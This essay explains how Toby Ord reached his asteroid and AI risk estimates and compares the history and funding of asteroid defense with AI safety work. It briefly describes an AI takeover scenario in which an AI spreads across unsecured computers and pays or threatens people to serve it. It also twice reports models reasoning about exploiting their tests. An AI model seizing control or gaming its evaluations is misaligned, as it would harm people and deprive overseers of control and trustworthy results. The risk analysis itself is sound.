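# Toby Ord's The Precipice: asteroid defense as a model for funding work on AI risk

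## How Ord reached 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and 1 in 10 for AI

*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* (2020), by the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord, surveys the ways humanity could lose its future, from asteroid impacts to engineered diseases, and estimates the probability of each. Ord put the risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and comets and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. Unaligned AI here means AI that is more capable than humans and has goals that conflict with human values, so that people lose control of their future.

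Both numbers are probabilities of an existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) lists the forms it can take: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a dystopia with no way out. Existential risk therefore covers more than the risk of extinction. Ord dates the catastrophe to the moment when the potential is lost, even if the deaths come later. With an asteroid, that would be the last moment when a deflection mission or a food stockpile could still have worked.

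His estimates for the next hundred years fit in one table:

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
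| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human origin (such as nanotechnology) | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

AI makes up more than half of Ord's total risk estimate. In a passage that appears in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, Ord wrote that the total is "very sensitive to the estimates of the top few risks", and that those risks are among the least well understood.

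### The asteroid figure

Ord explained his reasoning on episode #72 of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation of which he was a trustee (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He said that astronomers sort asteroids by width and treat an impact as an extinction threat if the asteroid is at least 10 kilometres wide, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. Even an asteroid that size is tiny compared with the Earth, and most of the danger comes from the dust. The dust rises too high for rain to wash it out, blocks sunlight and cools the planet, which shortens growing seasons and makes crops fail.

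Astronomers think four asteroids of this size have orbits near Earth's, and that they have found all four. They can't be completely sure, but objects this large are fairly easy to see, telescopes can scan most of the sky, and the last discovery was a long time ago. They expect about 920 asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across and have found about 95 percent of them, which leaves roughly 46 undiscovered. They estimate the number still missing from the pace of discovery, since new finds become rarer as a search nears completion. An impact by an asteroid in this range could cause a severe global catastrophe, and Ord thought those near the top of the range might cause an existential one.

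In an average century, the chance that a 10-kilometre asteroid hits Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million, or one impact every 150 million years. The risk for the next century is lower because astronomers have plotted the orbits of the large asteroids they have found, and none will hit Earth in that time. Ord therefore put the next-century risk at no more than a hundredth of the average, or 1 in 150 million.

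The search lowered the estimate by revealing that the risk for this century had been low all along, without anyone having to deflect an asteroid. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord calls this kind of change evidential, as opposed to a causal change, in which people's actions make the world safer.

The table's figure of 1 in 1,000,000 is 150 times higher than 1 in 150 million, probably because the row covers comets as well as asteroids. NASA usually says that comets are about a hundred times less likely than asteroids to hit Earth. Ord accepted this, but told Wiblin and colleagues that it does not hold for the largest objects. Large objects make up a greater share of comets than of asteroids, and at 10 kilometres the raw chance of a hit is about the same for both. Comets also often travel faster relative to Earth, and the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed.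 Most important for the forecast, they arrive on very elongated orbits from the far reaches of the solar system, where telescopes struggle to detect them. Astronomers therefore can't clear them for the coming century as they have cleared the large asteroids. If large comets carry a risk of around 1 in 1.5 million per century, and no search has yet reduced it, rounding to the nearest power of ten gives 1 in 1,000,000.

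This reconstruction from Ord's figures leaves out his judgment about whether humanity would survive, so even the best-measured risk in the book rests partly on a guess. Experts can estimate the chance of a hit, but they know much less about whether humanity could survive one with stockpiled food or prevent it with a new way of deflecting the asteroid. Ord was surprised to learn that existing deflection methods would not work on an asteroid 10 kilometres across. A decent chance of survival would pull the estimate below the impact rate, while undetected smaller asteroids would push it up somewhat.

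### The AI figure

For AI there was nothing to count, so Ord split the question into two parts. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years at about 50 percent. If they do, he put the chance that humanity loses control of its future at about 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives the estimate:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 1 in 10.

Ord based the 50 percent partly on his own knowledge of the field (his first degree was in computer science) and partly on surveys. Typical AI experts and the public both gave about 50 percent for this century. He argued that anyone with a wildly different number ought to explain why.

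Ord supported the 20 percent with an analogy to other animals. Humans control their own destiny in a way that blackbirds and orangutans do not, because of their intelligence and their ability to communicate and work together. An AI more intelligent than humans would take away that advantage. Ord added that the people trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and are not that hopeful. He therefore found it hard to put the chance of coming through safely above 80 percent.

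Ord doubted that the danger would make developers stop, because the arguments about it will probably stay uncertain and estimates will differ. Some developers will think the risk is 50 percent and others will think it is 2 percent, and the optimists will go ahead, pushed by economic and military pressure.

Ord argued that an AI would not need a robot army to gain power. Hitler and Stalin were each one person, and they gained power by manipulating others. An AI system could spread to millions of unsecured computers and then pay, threaten or entice people into acting for it. If such a system took control but let people live, they would still have lost their potential, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. He did not claim that it would kill everyone.

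Ord concentrated on an AI system that seizes control, but he also wrote about a slow handover of power to AI and about deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. MichaelA could not tell whether the 1 in 10 estimate includes these other two scenarios. If it doesn't, Ord's estimate of the total risk from AI would be higher than 1 in 10.

Because the figure is a product, it is easy to see how it responds to news. Keep the chance of losing control at 20 percent and raise only the chance that people build such an AI:

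| Chance of building it | Chance of then losing control | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 70% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 20% | 18% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Faster progress in AI can therefore at most double Ord's estimate if the chance of losing control stays at 20 percent. A bigger increase would require raising that 20 percent, a figure for which he had no survey.

### How much evidence is behind each number

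The asteroid estimate starts from a catalogue of objects moving under well-understood physics. Humanity's survival so far provides a rough check that needs no astronomy. Homo sapiens has been around for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. The real rate must be far lower, and Ord infers from this record that all natural risks together come to less than about 1 in 2,000 per century. This upper limit is much too high to confirm 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids, but it does rule out a risk far above that estimate.

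The AI estimate cannot be checked this way, because humanity's long survival without superhuman AI is not evidence about what happens once it arrives. The surveys behind the 50 percent collected opinions, and the 20 percent is Ord's own judgment.

He thought this was a reason to be humble about the number, but not to assume it was tiny. Some scientists would start near zero and wait for proof of danger. Ord thought this habit might be useful in scientific debate, but that it isn't how a rational person forms beliefs. He thought a reasonable starting probability that humans would stay in control lay anywhere between 5 and 95 percent. Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, objected that this could justify worrying about everything, since people are most uncertain about dangers they haven't even thought of. Ord agreed that uncertainty is not enough without some positive reason for concern,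 but he thought the analogy with human intelligence provided one for AI.

This makes the AI estimate much easier to change. Ord described it as an average over a broad range of possible values, which new evidence could narrow quickly. He did not consider 2 percent unreasonable. He said that a factor of five is small when the estimate depends so much on judgment, and that people should do much the same things at 2 percent as at 10.

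### Ord's caveats

In the caption to his table, Ord warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That gives a range of about 1 in 30 to about 1 in 3 for AI, and roughly 1 in 3 million to 1 in 330,000 for impacts. Even if the AI estimate were three times too high and the impact estimate three times too low, the AI risk would still be about 11,000 times larger. Critics have asked whether a factor of 3 is a wide enough margin.

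Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to keep these personal estimates separate from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book. He did not expect his arguments to compel readers to accept the estimates. But he felt it would be almost irresponsible to write a book about these risks and call them "serious" or "severe" without saying whether he meant one in a million or one in ten.

Ord's total of 1 in 6 already includes his expectation that humanity will respond to the risks. If people mostly kept ignoring them, his total would be about 1 in 3, though he admitted that "business as usual" is hard to define. He expected AI and engineered pandemics to prompt much of the response, as the technologies matured and near misses made their power impossible to ignore. The 1 in 10 for AI therefore assumes some future safety work and is not an estimate of the danger if nobody did anything.

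### What he has said since

In a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed his estimates for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and concluded that "none of them have moved that far" from the rounded values in the book. He thought climate risk had gone down and nuclear risk had gone up. The changes for pandemics and AI were mixed, with no clear direction overall. He did not revisit asteroids.

Ord's good news on AI was mostly about the technology. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned by trial and error, without any information about human values. Language models, which had since overtaken them, learn a great deal about ethics from human writing and are not inherently agents pursuing goals. Ord thought the challenge had shifted from teaching AI systems what people value to making the systems care about it. He also welcomed governments' new interest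 in AI. But he feared that the race between the largest technology companies would push AI labs into riskier releases.

80,000 Hours asked Ord in 2025 whether his 1 in 10 estimate had gone up or down. "I'm not sure," he replied, and gave much the same reasons on both sides. By November one of the reassuring points looked weaker. In Metacast's *#131 Toby Ord* (2025), a podcast transcript, he explained that developers had gone back to trial-and-error training to improve their language models at programming and mathematics, and that this had made the models more like agents again. Some models reasoned about how to exploit their tests. When the host reminded him that the book had called the case for AI risk "clearly speculative", Ord answered that it was "certainly less speculative now".

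Ord's view of when powerful AI will arrive has become more definite. His March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, defined as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which implies about a 90 percent chance of arrival within a century. This threshold differs slightly from the one he used in 2020, but it is close enough to try in the old calculation. Replacing the 50 percent chance of arrival with 90 percent, and keeping the chance of losing control at 20 percent, gives a risk of 18 percent. For the risk to return to 1 in 10, the chance of losing control would have to fall to about 11 percent. Ord has not published this calculation, but it is consistent with his uncertainty in 2025, since greater confidence that the technology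 is coming raises the risk and some luck in the form it has taken lowers it.

Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises an interview recorded that July, in which Ord repeated the 2038 median and called for a moratorium on superintelligence. He pointed out that even a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, so his argument did not depend on the 1 in 10 estimate.

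## What asteroid defense achieved, and whether AI risk can follow it

Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that "no other existential risk is as well-handled as that of asteroids and comets", as quoted in Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. He was thinking mainly of Spaceguard, the search for near-Earth asteroids (those whose orbits bring them close to Earth's) that are wider than one kilometre. The US Congress mandated the search in 1998, and NASA mostly runs it.

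### How the search began

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was surprised by how recent the idea of asteroid risk is. People had long known that small rocks fall from the sky, but nobody had seen one make a crater, and volcanoes make craters too. Scientists didn't confirm that asteroids cause craters until 1960. In 1980, a team led by Luis Alvarez and his son Walter proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers then took the problem to Congress and won support from both parties.

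Asteroid researchers had a costed plan early on. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro 1994) described an international team's proposal for six telescopes spaced around the world. The team expected to catalogue more than 95 percent of the threatening objects within 30 years, for $300 million. Until then, a handful of observers with small telescopes had done almost all the searching.

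The article appeared just before comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter in July 1994. Some fragments left scars larger than the Earth in Jupiter's atmosphere, and Astronomy (2025) calls the collision a wake-up call for Congress and NASA. Two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, followed in 1998. That year Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids wider than a kilometre. Astronomers had by then found about 200 of them, or some 20 percent of the total.

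NASA's goal was to find 90 percent of them, and it got there in 2011, according to Works in Progress' *Asteroid spotting* (2021). In 2005 Congress had added a harder target: 90 percent of the objects wider than 140 metres, roughly the size at which an impact can level a city. NASA gave these counts for August 2025, from which the last column follows:

| Width | Year of Congress's order | Found | Estimated still to find | Share found |
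| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 1 km | 1998 | 874 | 50 | 95% |
| Over 140 m | 2005 | 11,373 | 14,000 | 45% |

NASA was due to meet the second target by 2020, but at its current pace it would need about another 30 years, according to The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids*. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter November 2026* lists 42,832 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, including 2,301 discovered since January.

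### NEO Surveyor and DART

Asteroids that are very dark or in the Sun's glare are hard to find with telescopes on the ground. In February 2013, a rock about 20 metres wide approached undetected from the Sun's direction and exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. About a thousand people were hurt, mostly by flying glass.

NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to deal with this blind spot. NASA plans to station it about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth in the direction of the Sun, where it will look for the infrared glow of objects warmed by the Sun. It will observe in two infrared bands at once, so astronomers can work out an object's temperature and use that to estimate its size. Visible light is a poor guide to size because a small bright asteroid can reflect as much as a large dark one.

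In late October 2026 NASA (2026) declared the sunshade for its NEO Surveyor telescope ready. According to *小惑星を探す望遠鏡の巨大な日よけ NASA宇宙望遠鏡「NEOサーベイヤー」の組み立て進む* (2026), an article on the Japanese space news site sorae, the shade is about six metres long and lets the telescope look as close as 45 degrees to the Sun. Asteroids on orbits like Earth's, which are the most likely to hit Earth, tend to appear in that part of the sky. The telescope will launch in September 2027 at the earliest. The mission should last at least five years and find at least two thirds of the near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres. The Planetary Society says it will take ten years to find 90 percent.

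The telescope is popular but has had setbacks. In 2022 NASA cut its funding by more than 30 percent, and the National Space Society, an advocacy group, reports that this and a reduced request for the following year delayed it by at least two years. NASA later committed to a development cost of $1.2 billion and a launch by June 2028. By a 2025 House hearing the project was ahead of that schedule, and *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* describes broad support from both parties.

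NASA has also tested deflection. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, at about 14,000 miles per hour and changed the moon's course. A European probe, Hera, had reached the pair by the end of October 2026 and was taking detailed pictures of both. But the successful test did not provide a working defense. In February 2026 The Washington Times (2026) reported that space officials said humanity had no way to deflect the thousands of city-threatening asteroids still untracked.

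### What kind of success it was

Spaceguard succeeded by finding the large asteroids and showing that they would miss.

Astronomers once thought the asteroid Apophis might hit Earth in 2068. In March 2021, they measured its distance and speed with radar dishes at Goldstone and Green Bank in the United States. Together with telescope observations, these measurements cut the uncertainty about its position at its 2029 flyby from hundreds of kilometres to a few. This ruled out the remaining impact scenarios, including the one in 2068, although the asteroid's orbit had not changed. ESA says Apophis then came off the list of possible impactors.

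Ord puts the chance of Earth being hit by an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide at about 1 in 6,000 in an average century. If astronomers have found 95 percent of these asteroids and none of those is on course to hit Earth, the remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5 percent. The chance is then a twentieth of the average, or 1 in 120,000, which is Ord's figure for the next century. The search also showed that there were fewer large asteroids than people had feared. Sagan and Ostro expected about 2,000 that were at least a kilometre wide, and NASA now estimates fewer than 1,000.

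In Ord's terms, Spaceguard brought an evidential change, like learning that the climate is less sensitive to carbon dioxide than people feared. A search modeled on it would be reassuring only if the danger turned out not to be there.

The search was still worth doing for more than reassurance, because it could have led to a real reduction in risk. If one of the 874 asteroids had been on a collision course, astronomers would probably have had decades of notice, and people could have used that time to build a deflection mission or store food.

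### The limits

Ord himself has reservations about this success, beginning with deflection. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide has a thousand times the mass of one 1 kilometre wide, so deflecting it is about a thousand times harder. It has roughly 360,000 times the mass of a 140-metre asteroid of the same material. Ord didn't blame the engineers for working on smaller asteroids, which hit far more often, but he thought they had failed to make clear that their methods applied only to those sizes. Nearly all the progress since 2011 therefore concerns the loss of a city or a region, which would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe.

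Comets are the other large gap. ESA's catalogue has 125 near-Earth comets, against almost 43,000 asteroids, and the comet announced in autumn 2026 was the first in more than two years. Sagan and Ostro expected only a few months' warning of a comet from beyond the outermost planet, and gas and dust would hide the solid core that astronomers would need to track. They thought civilisation probably could not afford an adequate defense against such comets. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that astronomers had been right to start with asteroids, but that studying comets might now matter more. He had no method to suggest, but wanted some astronomers to look for radically new ones.

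### The deflection dilemma

The remaining limit is that deflection technology might create more risk than it removes. Sagan and Ostro argued that anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can, with more effort, steer a harmless one towards it. In 1994 they put the natural chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact in the next century at one in a few thousand. If misuse by a tyrant, a fanatic or a careless operator was more likely than that, building the technology would make people less safe. Some objected that only a madman would deliberately aim an asteroid at Earth, but Sagan and Ostro replied that madmen sometimes run modern states. They doubted that any international control could be reliable enough to prevent misuse.

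One proposal was to search for dangerous asteroids now but build deflection systems only after finding a real threat. Large impacts are hundreds of thousands of years apart, and a good survey would probably give decades of warning, so humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting. The technology would probably also be cheaper and safer by then. Ord accepts that deflection methods could be misused.

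Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, thinks the worry that asteroids could be used as weapons is overstated. It argues that an asteroid would make a poor one because it takes months or longer to arrive, is hard to hide, and may devastate the attacker's own country along with the target. Aiming an asteroid at Earth is also harder than making it miss, and the attacker would then have to stop others from deflecting it. Anyone able to do all this could get other weapons of mass destruction more cheaply. Founders Pledge concedes that its argument about military usefulness is its weakest, because armed forces sometimes build weapons that serve no clear purpose, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. It also expects the danger to grow if people settle other parts of the solar system.

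These are good reasons to think misuse unlikely, but Sagan and Ostro were comparing it with an asteroid impact, which is also very unlikely. Spaceguard has since lowered the estimated risk from asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometres to about 1 in 120,000 for the century, so even a very small chance of misuse could outweigh the benefit of a standing defense against them. Works in Progress similarly sees little point in preparing such systems while no asteroid is on its way. The case for deflection is stronger for smaller asteroids, which are far more common and mostly still untracked. Governments have done roughly what Sagan and Ostro advised. They have run a large search, tested deflection once on a small object, and kept no system on standby.

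### Why Ord doubted that AI would go the same way

Sagan and Ostro had already asked who was systematically trying to list all the improbable disasters that could end civilisation. Their candidates included pandemics, biological weapons and runaway warming, but not AI.

In 2020, Arden Koehler asked Ord whether people could apply the lessons of asteroids to the other existential risks. Ord had just called the asteroid campaign "a real success story in navigating the political scene", but he said he was "not that optimistic", partly because the campaign had been lucky. A comet's collision with Jupiter had made the news, and Hollywood had released two films at the right moment. He was somewhat hopeful because worrying about asteroids had also seemed outlandish, and the astronomers had overcome this.

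I think luck explains only part of what asteroid defense achieved, since the telescope plan was older than both the comet and the films.

When the public began to care about asteroids, the scientists had a proposal ready for Congress to approve. Koehler pointed out that AI and engineered diseases had also already been the subject of films and plenty of media attention, and Ord agreed.

Robert Wiblin, the other interviewer, suggested that asteroids were an easier sell because nobody can really deny that a rock hitting the Earth does damage, and because the search was cheap enough for one country to take on. Ord accepted the point about denial but later qualified it. Most of the harm from a large impact would come from dust blocking the sunlight, and a determined sceptic could dispute that. Sagan and others met fierce resistance when they argued that smoke from a nuclear war would cool the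 planet in much the same way, partly because nuclear weapons were a political issue. Sound physics helped the astronomers, but it also helped that asteroids were not a political issue and nobody had a reason to oppose them.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who founded the effective altruism movement with Ord, is more hopeful about the precedent. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) treats Spaceguard as a success in managing a risk of extinction. The history supports a modest version of that hope, because a government spent decades funding efforts to reduce a danger that no living person had experienced. Whether the precedent justifies more hope than that depends on how closely the risk from AI resembles the risk from asteroids.

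### Where the two cases differ

Ord said that once astronomers have an asteroid's orbit, working out when it will hit is "just high school physics". He contrasted this with supervolcanoes. If instruments picked up a surge of magma under Yellowstone, nobody could say whether an eruption was one year away or seventy, because nobody has ever recorded the build-up to a supervolcano's eruption. AI risk is closer to the supervolcano case, because researchers can see worrying behaviour in a model but have no past case of humans losing control to compare it with. One developer can therefore put the danger at 50 percent and another at 2 percent.

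Spaceguard also had a measurable goal. Congress could ask astronomers to find 90 percent of a fixed population of asteroids, and they could estimate how close they were. AI systems are not a fixed population because developers keep making new ones, and a clean result for this year's model is weak evidence about a more capable one next year. Asteroids also don't react to being observed, whereas Ord noted in 2025 that some models had reasoned about how to exploit their tests.

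The advice to search for threats first and build defenses later doesn't carry over well to AI risk. It works for asteroids because the danger is no greater this decade than in any other and a survey would probably give long warning. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. If safety researchers waited for proof of a threat before working on a remedy, they could have very little time left.

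One country could pay for Spaceguard and protect everybody without needing other governments to agree or hold back. A single country can also fund AI safety research that others can use. Slowing AI development is different, because a country or company that holds back has to worry about rivals who don't. Even asteroid defense, which was cheap and had support from both US parties, missed its 2020 deadline and lost funding in 2022.

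AI companies sell the technology that creates the risk, and their customers want it, whereas nobody makes money from asteroids heading for Earth. If companies ever mine asteroids, they may develop ways of moving them that planetary defense could use. The 1998 mandate required NASA to search for asteroids and cost no industry anything, but the moratorium on superintelligence that Ord called for in July 2026 would require some of the world's largest companies to stop work on the product they are racing to build.

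## What the comparison of budgets shows

Ord complained in *The Precipice* that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on "ensuring that the technologies we develop do not destroy us". Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020) printed the line shortly before the book came out. The article also reported that the body that upholds the Biological Weapons Convention had a budget of $1.4 million a year, smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Wiblin and colleagues noted that the body had four employees.

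Ord also proposed a target for spending on existential risks. He estimated that current spending was less than a thousandth of a percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He wanted to raise it at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, and thought 1 percent might be a good goal in the longer term. The world economy was then worth a little under $90 trillion, so spending would rise from under $900 million a year to something like $90 billion, and eventually to about $900 billion. Lacey's *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* summarises a talk in which Ord suggested beginning with 1 percent.

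Comparisons like these show how small a sum is, but not how large it should be. They also depend on which spending is counted. The $1.4 million paid for the treaty's tiny staff, whereas the United States alone spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, according to Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They add that much of that money does little against the most extreme biological threats. Ord himself recommended a modest $80 million a year for the treaty body.

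### What the two budgets pay for

For five years after Congress ordered the search for 140-metre asteroids in 2005, NASA spent roughly $4 million a year on planetary defense, meaning all its work to find, track and deflect near-Earth objects. This was less than the travel budget of NASA's headquarters staff. The figures below come from Dreier (2019), *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*.

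| Fiscal year | Planetary defense | Of which DART, the deflection test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | $3.3 million | – |
| 2010 | $5.8 million | – |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | – |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | – |
| 2016 | $50 million | $6.4 million |
| 2018 | $76 million | $41 million |
| 2019 | $157 million | $98 million |

Later totals are harder to establish. In 2021 NASA planned to spend $174 million in fiscal 2023 on the NEO Surveyor telescope alone, more than the whole program had cost in 2019. A year later it asked for only $39.9 million, as *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* reported. NASA's request for fiscal 2027 left out the agency's actual spending for the last completed year, which The Planetary Society called a historic departure. Comparisons therefore still usually use the round figure of $150 million from 2019.

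Most of that $150 million had little to do with existential risk. NASA reached its goal for asteroids wider than a kilometre in 2011, when the program cost under $8 million a year. The big budgets came later and paid for work on smaller asteroids and for DART, which took more than 60 percent of the money in 2019.

The budget did not grow in response to a finding that the danger was worse, either. Dreier, who directs space policy at The Planetary Society, points out that the arguments for searching were the same in 2019 as in 2005. A 2010 National Research Council report helped, but he thinks the first two funding increases owed a lot to NASA's plans for astronauts. The agency needed to find suitable asteroids because it wanted to send people to one and, later, to drag a small one into orbit around the Moon. The explosion over Chelyabinsk came too late to explain the second increase, because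 the White House had already settled its budget request. Congress then began paying for DART before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier suspects this was because the Maryland laboratory managing the mission had no other upcoming planetary project.

Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million in 2020 on reducing existential risk from AI. NASA was then spending 3 to 15 times as much on asteroids, so his complaint was fair.

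The totals in Ord's comparison are out of date. The figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of donors compiled in mid-2026, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the first sum and $1 billion of the second. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. The list also includes work that Ord did not count, such as work on AI welfare.

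On the other hand, it covers only donors, not governments or AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding had overtaken philanthropy around 2023. If that still holds, the total is more than twice the donors' share even without the companies. Donors alone will probably give about 12 times as much to AI safety in 2026 as NASA spent on planetary defense in 2019.

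### Why money cannot simply follow probability

Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids and comets. Setting budgets in proportion to these estimates would work badly. If asteroid defense kept its $150 million a year, AI would need $15 trillion a year, about half the size of the US economy. If AI safety kept its $1.8 billion, asteroid defense would get $18,000 a year, not enough to employ one astronomer.

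The size of a risk doesn't determine what the next dollar can do about it. Astronomers needed telescopes, staff and time, and once they had found nearly all the large asteroids there was not much left to buy. Ord therefore multiplies importance by tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the value of solving the whole problem, which for an existential risk depends mainly on its probability. Tractability is how much of the problem people would solve by increasing resources by a given percentage. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem has now, since an extra dollar is a larger percentage increase when the budget is small. Written out with units, the product is:

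(value of solving the problem) × (share solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The percentages cancel, which leaves the value of an extra dollar.

If asteroids and AI were equally tractable, then on Ord's 2020 figures for AI spending and NASA's $150 million for asteroids, an extra dollar would have done between 300,000 and 1.5 million times as much good on AI. With $1.8 billion going to AI, the ratio falls to about 8,000. That is still enormous, but the method never leads to spending $15 trillion because each increase in spending makes the next one less valuable.

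The comparison is weakest in its assumption that the two problems are equally tractable. Asteroid hunters could count their targets, but nobody can say how much of the risk from AI another 1 percent of funding would remove. If the technical problem can't be solved in time, extra funding for some kinds of research might remove almost none of it.

### What a life saved from an asteroid costs

Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, tried to work out what the asteroid money had bought. His report, a working draft from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, uses this formula:

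cost per life saved = Cost / (P × D × A)

*Cost* is the amount spent on the search, about $600 million. *P* is the probability of an impact in the next century, as estimated before the search. *D* is the damage, measured as the expected number of lives lost in an impact. *A* is the chance that early detection would let people avert that damage. A search that finds nothing on course for Earth counts as saving nobody.

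| | Asteroids of 1 to 10 km | Asteroids of 10 km or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | $600 million | $600 million |
| P | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| D | 1.9 billion lives | 1 trillion lives |
| A | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Lives saved on average | 19,000 | about 33,000 |
| Cost per life | about $31,600 | about $18,000 |

The 1.9 billion is a quarter of a world population of 7.5 billion, following a NASA report from 1992. The trillion is the expected number of future lives lost if an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide hits. Newberry assumed that such an asteroid has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and that extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives if humanity would otherwise have stayed on Earth. Humanity's future would be far shorter if a risk like Ord's 1 in 6 recurred every century, a possibility central to the philosopher David Thorstad's model.

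For comparison, Newberry says that US agencies value a statistical life at around $9 million and that the most effective traditional charities save a life for about $3,500. The search for 1 to 10 kilometre asteroids was therefore an excellent use of public money, though not the cheapest way to save lives.

That result holds even though the inputs are quite uncertain. The 1 in 20 is only a placeholder, because nobody has averted an impact and Newberry did not want to discuss deflection in detail. But even at 1 in 100, the cost would be about $158,000 per life, far below what US agencies will pay. The $600 million may also be too high. Dreier's figures for searching alone, without DART, come to about $324 million from 2008 to 2019. Newberry cites an estimate of $70 million for the program's cost up to 2013, by which time NASA had already met its one-kilometre goal. At $70 million and 1 in 20,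 the cost per life drops to about $3,700, close to that of the best charities.

Newberry's figures for future work need more correction. He assumed that another $1.2 billion could remove nearly all the remaining risk from large asteroids. For asteroids 10 kilometres or more across, he multiplied Ord's figure for the next century, 1 in 150 million, by 100 trillion lives. That gives about 670,000 lives, and he arrived at a cost of just under $1,800 per life, which would be more cost-effective than the best charities.

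The calculation leaves out two factors that he had used for the past search, however: the 1 percent chance that such an impact would cause extinction, and the 1 in 20 chance of averting the damage. Putting them back multiplies the cost by 100 and then by 20:

$1,800 × 100 × 20 = $3.6 million per life.

His estimate of $75,000 per life for the remaining asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometres also omits the 1 in 20, and including it raises the figure to about $1.5 million. Both corrected figures are still under $9 million, so a government could defend the spending. But for what it costs to save one life this way, a donor could save several hundred through a good charity. This fits the view in Works in Progress that asteroid spotting probably needs no more money.

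### Whether asteroids answer the Pascalian objection

Some people dismiss work on existential risk as Pascalian, meaning that the case for it rests on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake. The usual illustration is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. You hardly believe the promise, but the reward is so large that its expected value seems to favour handing the wallet over.

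Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, uses planetary defense as an example. He puts the chance of a planet-killing collision at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and observes that most people are glad somebody is dealing with it. Airline pilots likewise train for engine failures, which happen about once in 400,000 flight hours. Lewis concludes that ordinary prudence applies to risks of 1 in a million or more, while 1 in 10 billion could reasonably count as Pascalian. If so, worrying about a 1 in 10 risk from AI, or even a 1 in 1,000 risk, is far from Pascalian.

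Newberry's inputs make the asteroid example less helpful than it looks. They allow a calculation of how much the search reduced the risk of extinction:

1/1,500,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1 in 3 billion, or about 3 in 10 billion.

That is the whole program's effect, and it is much closer to Lewis's example of a Pascalian probability than to his safe threshold. If governments had paid $600 million for that alone, they would have set a striking precedent.

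Congress had a much more ordinary reason to pay for the search. It also had a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe that would have killed about 1.9 billion people, and that probability is above Lewis's threshold. The search was worth funding even if Congress counted only American lives. Americans would make up about 840 of the 19,000 lives saved on average, and at $9 million each they would be worth $7.5 billion, more than 12 times the cost. Given these benefits and Dreier's account of astronauts and a laboratory short of work, asteroid spending gives no evidence that governments will pay for tiny chances of preventing extinction.

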